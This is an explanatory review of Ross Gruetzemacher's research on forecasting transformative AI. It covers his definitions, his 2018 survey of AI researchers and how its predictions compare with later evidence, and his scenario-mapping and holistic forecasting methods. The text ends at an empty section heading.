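# Ross Gruetzemacher's research on methods for forecasting AI progress

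## What is Gruetzemacher's research program, and what does he mean by transformative AI?

Ross Gruetzemacher studies how to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) at Wichita State University. He focuses mostly on transformative AI, which is AI that could profoundly change society, whether or not it matches humans in general. Forecasters in this field usually ask when such AI will arrive. In his doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2020) asked how best to forecast it, and his other papers on the subject each address part of that question.

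### The work in order

Gruetzemacher came to forecasting from engineering. He earned degrees in mechanical and computational engineering, worked for a year as a data scientist, and received a PhD in business from Auburn University in August 2020. He then taught for a year at the University of Memphis before joining Wichita State in August 2021.

The program began with *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey in which Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people attending three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of paid human work. A journal published the survey in December 2020 under a new title that replaced "transformative AI" with "extreme labor displacement", which arguably better describes what the questions measured.

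In June 2019 he published, as sole author, a framework for "holistic" forecasting, a repeating process that combines data, expert judgment and maps of possible developments. In his dissertation, which followed in July 2020, he tested a range of techniques on transformative AI, including interviews, analysis of publication data and an expert panel, to see which were worth using again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) presents a research agenda for the whole field that came out of the panel. It appeared first as a preprint and the following year in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

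Gruetzemacher worked with Jess Whittlestone, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, on what "transformative" should mean. They had a draft by 2019. Their 2022 paper, *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three levels of societal change.

Since the late 2010s, Gruetzemacher has also helped develop Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams playing governments and technology companies race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 sessions of the game. The designers meant it mainly for teaching, but they also use it to explore plausible futures.

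On that paper, from February 2025, he listed affiliations with Wichita State's business school, the Transformative Futures Institute, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's undated profile, *Ross Gruetzemacher*, lists him as executive director of the institute, assistant professor of business analytics at Wichita State, and research affiliate at CSER. His academic rank may have changed since the profile was written.

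### Some terms from forecasting

Gruetzemacher and colleagues use chess as an example in the research agenda. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the curve. The extended curve showed a program passing the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year he lost his match to IBM's Deep Blue. This is statistical forecasting, in which the forecaster extrapolates from past data or fits a model to it. The rating is the indicator, a measured variable whose trend carries information about progress. The forecasting target is the precisely stated event or quantity being forecast, here a program stronger than the human champion.

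Few AI targets are so convenient to forecast. The agenda adopts the governance researcher Allan Dafoe's criteria for a good target, which should be clearly defined, have an outcome that nobody can dispute afterwards, be likely to occur fairly soon, and give decision makers some useful signal of progress when it occurs. "Machine intelligence" in general, the most common target of past forecasts, fails nearly all of these criteria. There is no agreed measure of progress toward it, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

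When forecasters lack enough data, they use judgmental forecasting, which means collecting people's opinions through surveys, panels, prediction markets or tournaments. In the Delphi technique, which is one way to run a panel, the organizer sends questionnaires to experts who stay anonymous to one another, summarizes their answers, sends them the summary and asks again. Hybrid methods combine data with judgment.

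Scenario planners describe several plausible futures and prepare for each, without deciding which is most likely. Herman Kahn developed the approach at the RAND Corporation in the 1960s, and it became famous after Royal Dutch Shell used it and came through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. Gruetzemacher's program is based on the view that forecasters of transformative AI need all of these methods together, because extrapolation requires a record of past values, which doesn't exist for an unprecedented technology.

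### Two definitions from 2019

In the survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in 50% or more of economically useful work. The definition covers both human-level AI and a large collection of narrow systems that together do the work, an arrangement the researcher Eric Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. They acknowledged that the field had no consensus on where to set the threshold.

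Having a number is an advantage in a forecasting target, but the questionnaire did not quite measure what the definition describes. It never used the term "transformative AI" and instead asked respondents when AI systems could feasibly complete 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks at or above the level of a typical human. "Human tasks" meant all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay. AI could feasibly do a task without replacing the people who do it, because employers may take years to adopt a system that works, or may never adopt it. Half of all distinct tasks is also not the same as half of all work, since a task that a few hundred people perform counts as much as one that fills millions of working days. The authors did distinguish tasks from jobs, giving the example of an AI that does half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer.

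The framework, which appeared five months after the survey preprint, defined transformative AI much more loosely, as any set of AI technologies with the potential to dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life of social groups. This definition dropped the labor threshold and no longer required that any change actually occur.

The two definitions classify some systems differently. Suppose a government uses AI to watch its whole population and makes organized dissent impossible. This would count as transformative under the framework's definition because it dramatically reshapes a social structure, but not under the survey's, because it replaces almost no workers. A forecaster who uses the framework's looser definition will capture more of the changes that matter but will find it harder to judge afterwards whether the forecast came true.

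### Three levels of transformation

Other definitions had similar problems. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote of a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and in 2018 Dafoe wrote of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected that neither phrase has a clear threshold. Meanwhile, consultancies and the White House were saying that AI was *already* transforming business and American life, so the same word was being used for changes as different in scale as new bank software and the agricultural revolution.

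Their proposed fix draws on history and has three components. The first, which every level shares, is practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would disrupt hospitals and trade enough to cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently changed how great powers weigh going to war with each other. The other two components vary by degree. Breadth is the number of areas of life that a change affects, and extremity is its size relative to the period. Electricity had far broader effects than nuclear weapons. They consider neither as extreme as the industrial revolution, which changed the long-run trends in income, health and energy use.

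| Level | What the technology has the potential to bring | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain or sector | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life, with a pervasive rise in productivity as one key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
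| Radically transformative AI | All of the above, and extreme enough to change the measures of human progress and well-being radically, or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The middle level unfortunately has the same name as the whole category, so a reader has to check which one a given author means.

Language models can illustrate all three levels. They would be narrowly transformative if their only lasting effect were on schools, where take-home essays stopped being evidence of what a pupil can do and no ministry could reverse the change. They would be transformative in the middle sense if firms in most sectors rebuilt their work around them, productivity rose across the economy, and switching them off became as unthinkable as switching off the power grid. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought continued scaling of language models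 could plausibly lead to this middle level. The models would reach the top level if developers joined them to strong decision-making systems that did most existing jobs and automated much of science, and if economic growth and health departed from their historical trends.

All three outcomes involve the same technology, but each needs a separate forecast. A forecaster would track the first through examination practice, the second through productivity statistics, and the third through long-run growth and life expectancy. The outcomes could arrive decades apart, so two people who disagree about when "transformative AI" will arrive may have no factual disagreement. The distinction also affects who should prepare, because an education ministry can deal with the first outcome largely on its own but not the other two.

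The levels also need not come in sequence. Steam power began as a single technology and led to the industrial revolution, whereas nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not directly lead to broader change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether AI would pass through the lower levels before becoming radically transformative, which would provide warning. They consider this question underexplored, and it matters because a government that expects a warning will wait for one before acting.

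The levels are weak forecasting targets, though, because they classify a technology by its potential, which nobody can observe directly, and irreversibility may take a generation to confirm. Even the school example is contestable. The paper defines irreversible change as involving something with no functional equivalent, and one could say that an essay written under supervision is equivalent to one written at home. Surveillance is also a borderline case. The authors place it at the narrow level but concede that it could reach much further if it made authoritarian rule robust. They acknowledge that claims about which AI developments lead to which level are likely to be highly subjective, and they look to economics for firmer measures of breadth and extremity. The scheme is good at stopping people from talking past each other, but anyone who wants to score a forecast still has to translate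 a level into something measurable, as the survey did with shares of tasks.

### The case against forecasting only dates

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a predicted date, or a probability distribution over dates, for the arrival of some kind of AI. When Gruetzemacher presented his framework in 2019, he said that forecasts consisting solely of timelines are undesirable. His framework itself produces dates, but he objected to giving a decision maker only a date.

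Part of his reasoning is that the target is ill-defined. There is no definitive test for human-level AI, and what satisfies one expert will not satisfy another. Surveys provide strong evidence of this. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount, the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. Asked when AI would outperform humans at all jobs, a question meant to be logically equivalent, respondents gave 120 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, cites medians of 2047 and 2116 from a later survey for a similar pair of questions. Some of that gap may be genuine, because full automation of labor requires deployment as well as capability. Even so, a date that moves by 69 years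 when the question changes is hard to use for planning.

Better definitions would only partly solve this problem. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, even when they use the same definition.

He also argued that many paths lead to the target. Human-level AI might come from a single algorithm or a combination of separate components, and AI might transform society through many narrow services without ever reaching human level. A forecast date averages over all these paths, so two experts can both answer "2045" while expecting different inventions to come first. Those experts should watch different indicators and would change their minds on different evidence, but nobody can tell that from the date alone.

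Forecasts are meant to improve decisions, but an official can't learn from a date alone which decisions would change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that probabilities have the same problem. A decision maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the trajectory would differ under different investments or diplomatic choices, along with plans that agencies revise when specified indicators cross a threshold.

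Planners need dates because timing determines which preparations are feasible, even when it doesn't determine which are desirable. A ten-year research effort on AI safety is a sensible response to a danger thirty years away but nearly useless against one four years away, however well planners have mapped the possible paths. The RAND report favors asking how to prepare for a range of futures, but it also says that if the forecasters who expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years are right, institutions would have to radically shorten their preparations or events might overtake them.

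Gruetzemacher has never really denied that timelines are useful. The abstract of his survey calls accurate forecasts and timelines "necessary" for preparing policy. In the research agenda, he and his colleagues say timelines are very important because they bear on catastrophic and existential risks, but probably lose value by predicting abstract, poorly defined things. Together, these passages support the view that a date is useful to the extent that it belongs to a stated scenario with a checkable target, a narrower claim than the 2019 wording might suggest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they would welcome separate timelines for many plausible scenarios, but that producing them is likely too difficult.

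## What did his 2018 survey of AI researchers predict, and how has it held up?

Most earlier surveys asked researchers when they expected "human-level AI" or something close to it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead asked about the share of human tasks AI could do, so respondents could date several levels of automation without having to agree on what counts as human-level. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks in 2018, and expected it to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

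### The sample and the questions

The team approached attendees at random at three conferences in the summer of 2018. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) are mainstream conferences and ran back to back in Stockholm in July. The Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI) followed in Prague in August. It included the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it attracted many people who work directly on building general systems.

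The team collected 406 email addresses, and 164 people (40.4%) completed the survey. The preprint reports completion rates of 37.5% for the Stockholm conferences and 50.6% for HLAI, but its own counts give 41.6% (119 of 286) and 37.5% (45 of 120), so HLAI attendees were slightly less likely to finish. The rates also make the sample look more representative than it is, because the 406 people had already agreed in person to take part.

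Besides asking about fixed years, the team asked about five scenarios. In the "narrow" scenarios, many specialized systems collectively do a given share of human tasks. In the "broad" ones, a single system does them. For each scenario, respondents gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. These are the median answers, in years from 2018:

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
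|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The answers to the two kinds of question were fairly consistent. Someone who expects AI to manage 60% of tasks in ten years should give somewhat better than even odds that it will manage 50% by then, and the median respondent gave even odds. This gap is small compared with the 75 years between the answers to two supposedly equivalent questions in the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

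Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Of the 164 respondents, 15 gave such an answer for both 99% scenarios, but only five did so for narrow systems doing half of tasks. The team left these answers out of the numerical analysis, so the results for 99% of tasks look somewhat earlier than the whole sample believed. They could have kept these answers, because a median can count "never" as later than any date.

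### How the authors combined the answers

Each person's three answers gave only three points on a probability curve, so the team filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution to them. This distribution covers only positive numbers and has a long right tail, which suits a waiting time that could be very long. The team chose the distribution's two parameters, shape and scale, by least squares, which minimizes the squared distance between the curve and the three answers.

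If a respondent answered 10, 25 and 50 years, a gamma distribution with a shape of 3 and a scale of about 9.3 years would fit those answers closely, reaching 10%, 50% and 90% at roughly 10.3, 25 and 49.8 years. It also implies probabilities the respondent didn't give, such as about 22% within 15 years.

The team then combined the curves by taking the median probability across respondents for each year. If three people's curves gave 20%, 40% and 95% for 2040, the combined curve would show 40%. Using the median limits the effect of extreme answers, which were common. The mean estimate for a 50% chance of a broad system doing 99% of tasks was 106 years, while the median was 50 years and the combined curve gave 56.5.

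They also drew 95% confidence bands around the combined curves by resampling the respondents 10,000 times. The bands show how much the result might have changed with a different sample of similar people, not how likely the experts were to be right. Answers to the fixed-year question covered the entire range of possibilities, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the question had "minimal value for quantitative forecasting".

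### The gap between conferences

HLAI attendees gave much earlier dates. To measure the difference, the team ran two regressions on the 157 respondents whose jobs counted as AI expertise, controlling for occupation, region and gender. The first modeled the logarithm of each person's 50% date, and the second modeled the logarithm of the gap between their 10% and 90% dates, a measure of uncertainty. The team estimated the two equations jointly using seemingly unrelated regressions, a method that allows their errors to be correlated.

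For the date of a broad system doing 99% of tasks, the HLAI coefficient was −0.774. If the logarithm is natural, HLAI attendees' forecasts were about 54% shorter than those of comparable people at the other conferences ($e^{-0.774} \approx 0.46$). The preprint gives only "log", without a base, but the team used R, where the default is the natural logarithm.

The journal version, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020), supports this reading. HLAI attendees' median forecast for a 50% chance of 90% automation was 15 years, compared with 25 or 32.5 years for the whole sample, depending on the type of system. The coefficients for 90% of tasks are close to −0.68, which implies forecasts about half as long if the logarithm is natural and about a fifth as long if it is base 10. The attendees' reported median is much closer to half the whole sample's than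 to a fifth.

The HLAI effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The main regression table contains 100 p-values. Ten are for HLAI, and nine of those are below 0.05. Four of the other 90 are below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce, so the evidence for the reported regional differences is weak.

They also concluded that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, but this is mostly because those attendees gave earlier dates. Halving all three answers also halves the gap between the first and the last. For 99% of tasks, the HLAI coefficients on the date and on the gap are almost identical for broad systems (−0.774 and −0.758) and are both −0.624 for narrow ones, so HLAI attendees were about as uncertain as everyone else relative to their dates. The claim that the nearest scenarios have the least uncertainty has the same problem. It is true in years, but the median 90% answer for narrow systems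 doing half of tasks is 5.7 times the 10% answer, compared with 3.3 times for a broad system doing 99%.

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, updated until January 2024) suggests two reasons AGI researchers might be optimistic, which could explain why HLAI attendees expected faster progress. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers probably also have the most relevant expertise, and the survey can't show which group to trust. HLAI attendees made up 45 of the 164 respondents, so the pooled medians partly reflect how many people the team happened to recruit in Prague.

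### Naïve calibration

The survey included four calibration questions about events that would resolve sooner, so that the team could later check how good each respondent was at forecasting. Not all of these events had resolved by the time of the preprint, so the team tried a shortcut they called naïve calibration. They assumed that nobody without inside information should give a future event a probability of 0% or 100%. Of the 157 experts, 41 had done so at least once, and the team added a variable identifying them to the regressions.

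They called the results inconclusive. The variable had no clear relationship with the predicted dates, but it did with uncertainty in the 99%-of-tasks scenario. For broad systems in that scenario, the share of variation the model explained rose by 1.85 percentage points for the date and 5.82 points for uncertainty, but it fell in six of the eight other comparisons. The increases are also questionable because the preprint gives identical starting values for the broad and narrow 99% scenarios, which looks like a copying error.

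The timing of one calibration question, about the team video game Dota 2, may also have been a problem. In June 2018, the AI company OpenAI announced that it aimed to beat a top professional team at The International, a Dota 2 tournament that August (OpenAI, 2018). It lost its matches there on August 22 and 23, during the HLAI conference. If the survey question was about that tournament, as seems likely, some HLAI attendees could have answered 0% because they had seen the result, and naïve calibration would have counted them as overconfident.

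### How the calibration questions turned out

A forecast that AI would win at the 2018 Dota 2 tournament was wrong, but it would have been right with a deadline eight months later. In early August 2018, OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against a strong team, four of whose five players had played professionally (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost to paiN Gaming and then to a group of Chinese stars, though both games were close for the first 20 to 35 minutes (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). By April 2019 it had beaten the world champions, OG, in two straight games (OpenAI, 2019).

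For self-driving cars, the answer depends on the level of automation as well as the date. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* explains that a Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, such as a particular area or certain weather, while a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates at Level 4. Compton's (2026) *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* reported that the company was offering driverless rides in 14 cities by September 2026. Commercial driverless service has arrived, but Waymo's cars are still not Level 5.

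Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not report the respondents' probabilities for either question, so nobody can score those forecasts from the preprint. This is unfortunate because these questions had the clearest outcomes in the survey, and the scores could have shown whether the optimists at HLAI were better forecasters than the people in Stockholm.

### Training compute

The survey's most clearly wrong forecast was about training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The team showed respondents an OpenAI plot in which the compute used to train leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, and asked how likely the trend was to continue. Their combined answers put the chance of it continuing for ten years at over 75%.

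Respondents should have been doubtful, given the cost this trend implied. Ten years of doubling every 3.5 months is about 34 doublings, a 20-billion-fold increase. If a large training run cost $1 million in 2018 and chips' performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) reports for the period since 2023, a run on the trend in 2028 would cost roughly $390 trillion. That is several times the world's annual economic output.

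The trend ended almost immediately. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis showing that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive model of 2017. At the old pace, compute would have grown more than a hundredfold in just two years.

Sevilla and colleagues also questioned whether a single 3.5-month trend had ever existed. They collected data on 123 systems, compared with 15 in the OpenAI analysis, and found what looked like two separate trends. Compute for ordinary systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. In late 2015 large companies began training models that initially used 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and compute for those doubled about every ten months. Fitting a single line to both groups counts the jump between them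 as part of the growth rate, so the line is too steep. The researchers were not confident in the division because they had few large models and used their judgment to decide which ones belonged in that group.

Growth has been fast since then, but much slower than the old rate of doubling every 3.5 months. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. From mid-2018 to November 2026, doubling every 5.2 months would have multiplied compute by about 600,000, compared with about 400 million at the old rate. Even the lower figure overstates the actual increase, because growth was slow at first.

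Some respondents may have taken "this trend" to mean exponential growth in general, which has continued. But the journal version used the compute answers to suggest that extreme labor-displacing AI was plausible within the decade. The compute forecast was too far off to support that conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right.

### Tasks and jobs

The survey's forecasts were that AI could do 40% of human tasks by 2023 and 60% by 2028. Neither forecast can be clearly tested, because there is no agreed list of human tasks and no measurement of how many of them AI can do. Respondents in 2018 disagreed even about the share AI could already do, which suggested that it would be hard to measure later.

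There is much better evidence for particular kinds of work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long the software tasks a model can complete would take a human expert. In May 2026 it found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If most paid tasks were like programming, the survey's 60% would look low. But paid tasks also include nursing, plumbing and cooking, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many physical tasks one counts.

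Data on business use measures how widely firms have adopted AI, not what share of tasks it can do. Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026) cites McKinsey figures in which 88% of organizations use AI but 81% see no measurable effect on profits. Only 1% of US executives call their generative AI deployments fully scaled. These figures could mean that AI can do only a small share of tasks, or that it can do a large share but firms have not yet reorganized to hand them over.

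Tasks can become automatable without jobs being lost. The Columbia report concludes that AI is mostly changing tasks within jobs, not eliminating whole jobs, although it also cites a 2025 study that links greater exposure to AI with lower employment, particularly among younger and college-educated workers. The 2018 survey did not forecast either outcome. In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues said that, by design, the survey led to no conclusions about economic impact. The journal version blurs the distinction between automatable tasks and job loss by describing a forecast that 90% of tasks would be automatable as a forecast of "90% labor displacement".

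A forecast of actual displacement would have to predict a different quantity. Researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale and elsewhere recently asked nearly 200 economists, AI professionals and other forecasters about the US labor force participation rate, as HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* describes. The government publishes that rate, so people will be able to check the forecasts, but they will still have to work out how much of any change AI caused.

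The journal version also differs from the preprint on early automation. Its abstract gives a 10% chance of automating 90% of tasks within 10 years and 99% within 15. The 10-year figure matches the preprint's median for narrow systems, but the preprint gives 25 or 30 years for 99% of tasks. Fifteen years is the preprint's figure for a *broad* system doing 90% of tasks, so the abstract's second figure may come from the wrong scenario. The difference matters because these figures support the abstract's argument that researchers should take extreme scenarios more seriously.

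### Other expert surveys

Gruetzemacher's survey gives the latest date in AI Impacts' comparison of twelve surveys, where the median date for an even chance of human-level AI ranges from 2035 to 2074. The 2074 date comes from the combined curve for a broad system doing 99% of tasks, the most demanding of his five scenarios. Using 90% instead would give 2051, earlier than the 2059 to 2061 found by three large surveys of machine learning researchers conducted between 2015 and 2022. Dates for his five scenarios run from about 2030 to 2074, so changing the threshold for the same respondents moved the date by more than the range across all twelve surveys.

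The 2018 respondents' median forecast for a broad system doing 90% of tasks was 32.5 years, or around 2050. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts when most members of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date that was also 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting, said 2047.

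The agreement is largely a coincidence, because the targets are so different. The institute's definition is easier to meet in that it excludes physical work, but it is harder in other ways. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, while the 2018 survey required only the level of a typical human. It must outperform that professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

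The institute's date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. If the chance of arrival is 80%, an overall probability of 50% corresponds to the 62.5% point of the conditional forecast. The experts' medians put the 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, so a rough interpolation gives 2057 or 2058. This figure is more suitable for comparison with the 2018 results, and it matches them less closely than the conditional date does.

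The median expert on the same panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete a 3.4-hour software task with 80% success, up from a 1.5-hour task when the survey opened on April 20. METR published its result for Mythos, 3 hours and 6 minutes, on May 8, three days before the survey closed. Most of the progress these experts expected over eight months had arrived in under three weeks, whereas the 2018 respondents had expected far too much growth in compute.

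## How do his scenario maps and holistic framework work?

The 2018 survey gave dates but didn't show which inventions the respondents expected along the way. Scenario planning addresses that kind of question, but a traditional exercise typically produces only two to eight scenarios, according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*. That may be enough for an oil company planning one large investment, but it would leave out most of the possible paths to human-level AI (HLAI).

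### An earlier attempt at a map

In 2009, 13 researchers working on human-level AI met to produce a roadmap, the kind of chart engineers use to plan the steps toward a product. The organizers wanted milestones along one agreed path, but participants tended to favor whichever path suited their own research. The group ended up with seven milestones, ranging from general video-game learning to an employment test for machines, on a grid with no arrows to show which technologies would lead to which. The organizers concluded that human-level AI was like a mountain with many routes up, where nobody at the bottom can tell which is easiest.

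Gruetzemacher and Paradice called this failure the best evidence for trying other techniques. It is fairly weak evidence, since those techniques might have failed too. But the 2009 group failed because its members couldn't agree on one route, and a map that can include every participant's route at least removes the need to agree.

### Four kinds of map

Gruetzemacher and Paradice use "scenario mapping" to mean techniques that set no strict limit on the number of scenarios and arrange them in a directed graph, a network of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a scenario, or possible development, such as a new technology, and each arrow means that one development helps cause another. These scenarios are much smaller than stories about the whole future, and a path through several nodes is closer to what a traditional planner would call a scenario.

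They found three existing techniques that fit. Scenario network mapping (SNM), which Dennis List proposed in 2005, is a workshop method for building large maps. Cognitive maps, which Robert Axelrod introduced to social science in the 1970s, are simpler diagrams of what people believe causes what. Fuzzy cognitive maps, from the 1980s, add a value between 0 and 1 for each node and a weight for each arrow, so an analyst can compute how a change in one node spreads to the others. These values are matters of degree, though, and don't give the probability that something will happen by a certain date.

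To get such probabilities, Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, proposed a fourth technique, judgmental distillation mapping (JDM). He compared the four like this:

| Technique | Usual number of scenarios | Numerical content | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNM | 30 to 50 | None | Time-consuming, needs 15 to 20 experts |
| Cognitive maps | 8 to 24 | None | Quick to make, but not rigorous and weak at developing scenarios |
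| Fuzzy cognitive maps | 8 to 18 | Some, of limited value | Make limited use of judgment |
| JDM | 6 to 30 | Probabilistic dates | Resource-intensive, needs a diverse group of experts |

He thought the table clearly demonstrated the advantages of his new methods, but its entries are his own assessments, not results from a trial of the four techniques on the same problem. The table also shows a trade-off, since JDM maps have dates but are smaller than SNM maps. Elsewhere in the paper, he expects JDM maps to have only six to twenty nodes.

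### Scenario network mapping, step by step

Scenario network mapping (SNM) is one component of Gruetzemacher's framework. In List's version, 15 to 20 people attend four half-day workshops over up to four weeks. They discuss past and present influences, generate possibilities, link these into a map, and then look for the underlying interests and worldviews. A group typically produces several hundred scenarios and keeps 30 to 50.

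The basic unit is the event tree. Participants write an event on a large sticky note in the middle of a sheet of paper, with its causes on smaller notes to the left and its consequences to the right. List also uses what he calls the holonic principle, which treats every node as both part of a larger system and a system of smaller parts. If "robot learning" is too vague to link to anything, the group can break it into components and link those.

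Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, adapted the workshops to artificial general intelligence. Their map shows technologies instead of events, with milestones in a separate layer, and AI experts could build it in two days:

1. In the first session (three hours), the experts name the core technologies behind current AI and split into a group for each. Each group lists recent milestones, votes on them with stickers, and builds event trees for the most important ones. The facilitator connects the trees on the wall with ribbon.
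2. In the second (five hours), they describe different visions of how AGI might arrive. One group works forward from today's technologies while another works backward from the visions. They merge duplicates and build event trees for the technologies that remain.
3. In the third (five hours), they revise these trees and the facilitator links them. Everyone votes on which parts matter most, and the group combines or removes others. Small teams then fill the gaps between paths and break down nodes that need more detail.
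4. In the last (three hours), they vote on the additions, settle the map, and add milestones that would indicate progress along each path.

Sixteen hours with 15 to 20 experts adds up to 240 to 320 hours of expert time, not counting the work of digitizing what is on the wall. The group produces a map of what might lead to what, with no dates or probabilities.

The voting seems to me the weakest step. Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommend SNM because it can reveal blind spots, and they encourage participants to be bold because the group will vote out anything irrelevant later. But a development that only one person in the room takes seriously will probably get few stickers, even though it could be the kind of blind spot the method is meant to reveal.

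They had tried the process once, with early-career AGI researchers, and used that trial to design the version above. A large majority of the participants found it illuminating and very valuable, which is encouraging for recruitment but weak evidence of the maps' quality.

### Judgmental distillation mapping, step by step

JDM begins with more material than any one expert could absorb. This includes historical data and extrapolations from it, existing forecasts, and scenarios from interviews, an SNM workshop or an earlier round of JDM. A forecaster, or preferably a team, breaks this material into manageable pieces and prepares questionnaires and interviews for individual experts, who don't have to meet.

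In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, the forecaster shows an expert a plot of an indicator with its trend extended into the future, and asks whether the extension is reasonable and, if not, what trend would be. The forecaster then asks about the economic limits on the trend and concerns that other experts have raised. Questions about cost might have improved the 2018 survey's forecast for training compute.

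Over several rounds, the team reduces the answers to a small map. Its starting points, or first-order nodes, are technologies that forecasters think they can predict with existing methods, such as the Delphi technique, prediction markets or panels of superforecasters. Each gets a probability distribution over dates. Later nodes are technologies that depend on earlier ones and that nobody can forecast well directly. The experts judge which earlier technologies would lead to each later one, and how strongly.

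The team then uses Monte Carlo simulation to calculate dates for the later nodes. A computer draws a random date for each first-order node from its distribution, calculates when the dependent technologies would follow, and repeats this many times. A technology's probability of arriving by 2040, for example, is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then.

Gruetzemacher illustrated this with a hypothetical map that included "adaptive learning" and next-generation natural language understanding. He chose the input distributions arbitrarily and said the result was not a forecast. Nodes like these would be hard to score, because people could disagree about whether a given language model has next-generation understanding. He acknowledged forecasters badly needed better methods for writing targets.

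### Why the links matter

An invented example shows how much depends on the arrows. Suppose technology C will follow if A and B both arrive, or if D arrives alone. By some fixed date, A has a 60% chance of arriving, B 50% and D 20%. If the three are independent, the chance of C is

$$1 - (1 - 0.6 \times 0.5)(1 - 0.2) = 0.44.$$

Now suppose that B becomes easier once A exists, so that B has an 80% chance if A occurs. The chance of C rises to

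$$1 - (1 - 0.6 \times 0.8)(1 - 0.2) \approx 0.58.$$

In the second case, B's overall chance could still be 50% if its chance without A were only 5%. Two teams could therefore agree on the forecast for every input and still differ by 14 percentage points on C. If D is independent of the others, the same three input forecasts are compatible with any probability for C from 28% to 60%.

Leaving out links can also make an estimate too high. If either A or B were enough for another technology, its chance would be 80% with independent inputs but only 62% with the linked ones, because they would tend to succeed or fail together. The error can go in either direction, so a team can't correct for missing links by raising all its estimates.

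Dates work similarly. If one run of a simulation gives 2031 for A, 2036 for B and 2040 for D, then C arrives in 2036, when A and B are both available. If D arrives in 2033 in the next run, C does too.

In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher gives each link a weight for the strength of the causal relationship, which experts are to judge. He gives no formula in the paper for turning a weight into a date, though he refers readers to the code for his illustration. He also doesn't discuss first-order technologies that tend to arrive together. This matters because many AI technologies depend on the same chips, funding and training methods. A simulation that draws their dates independently would make the assumption behind the 44% figure.

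### One cycle of the framework

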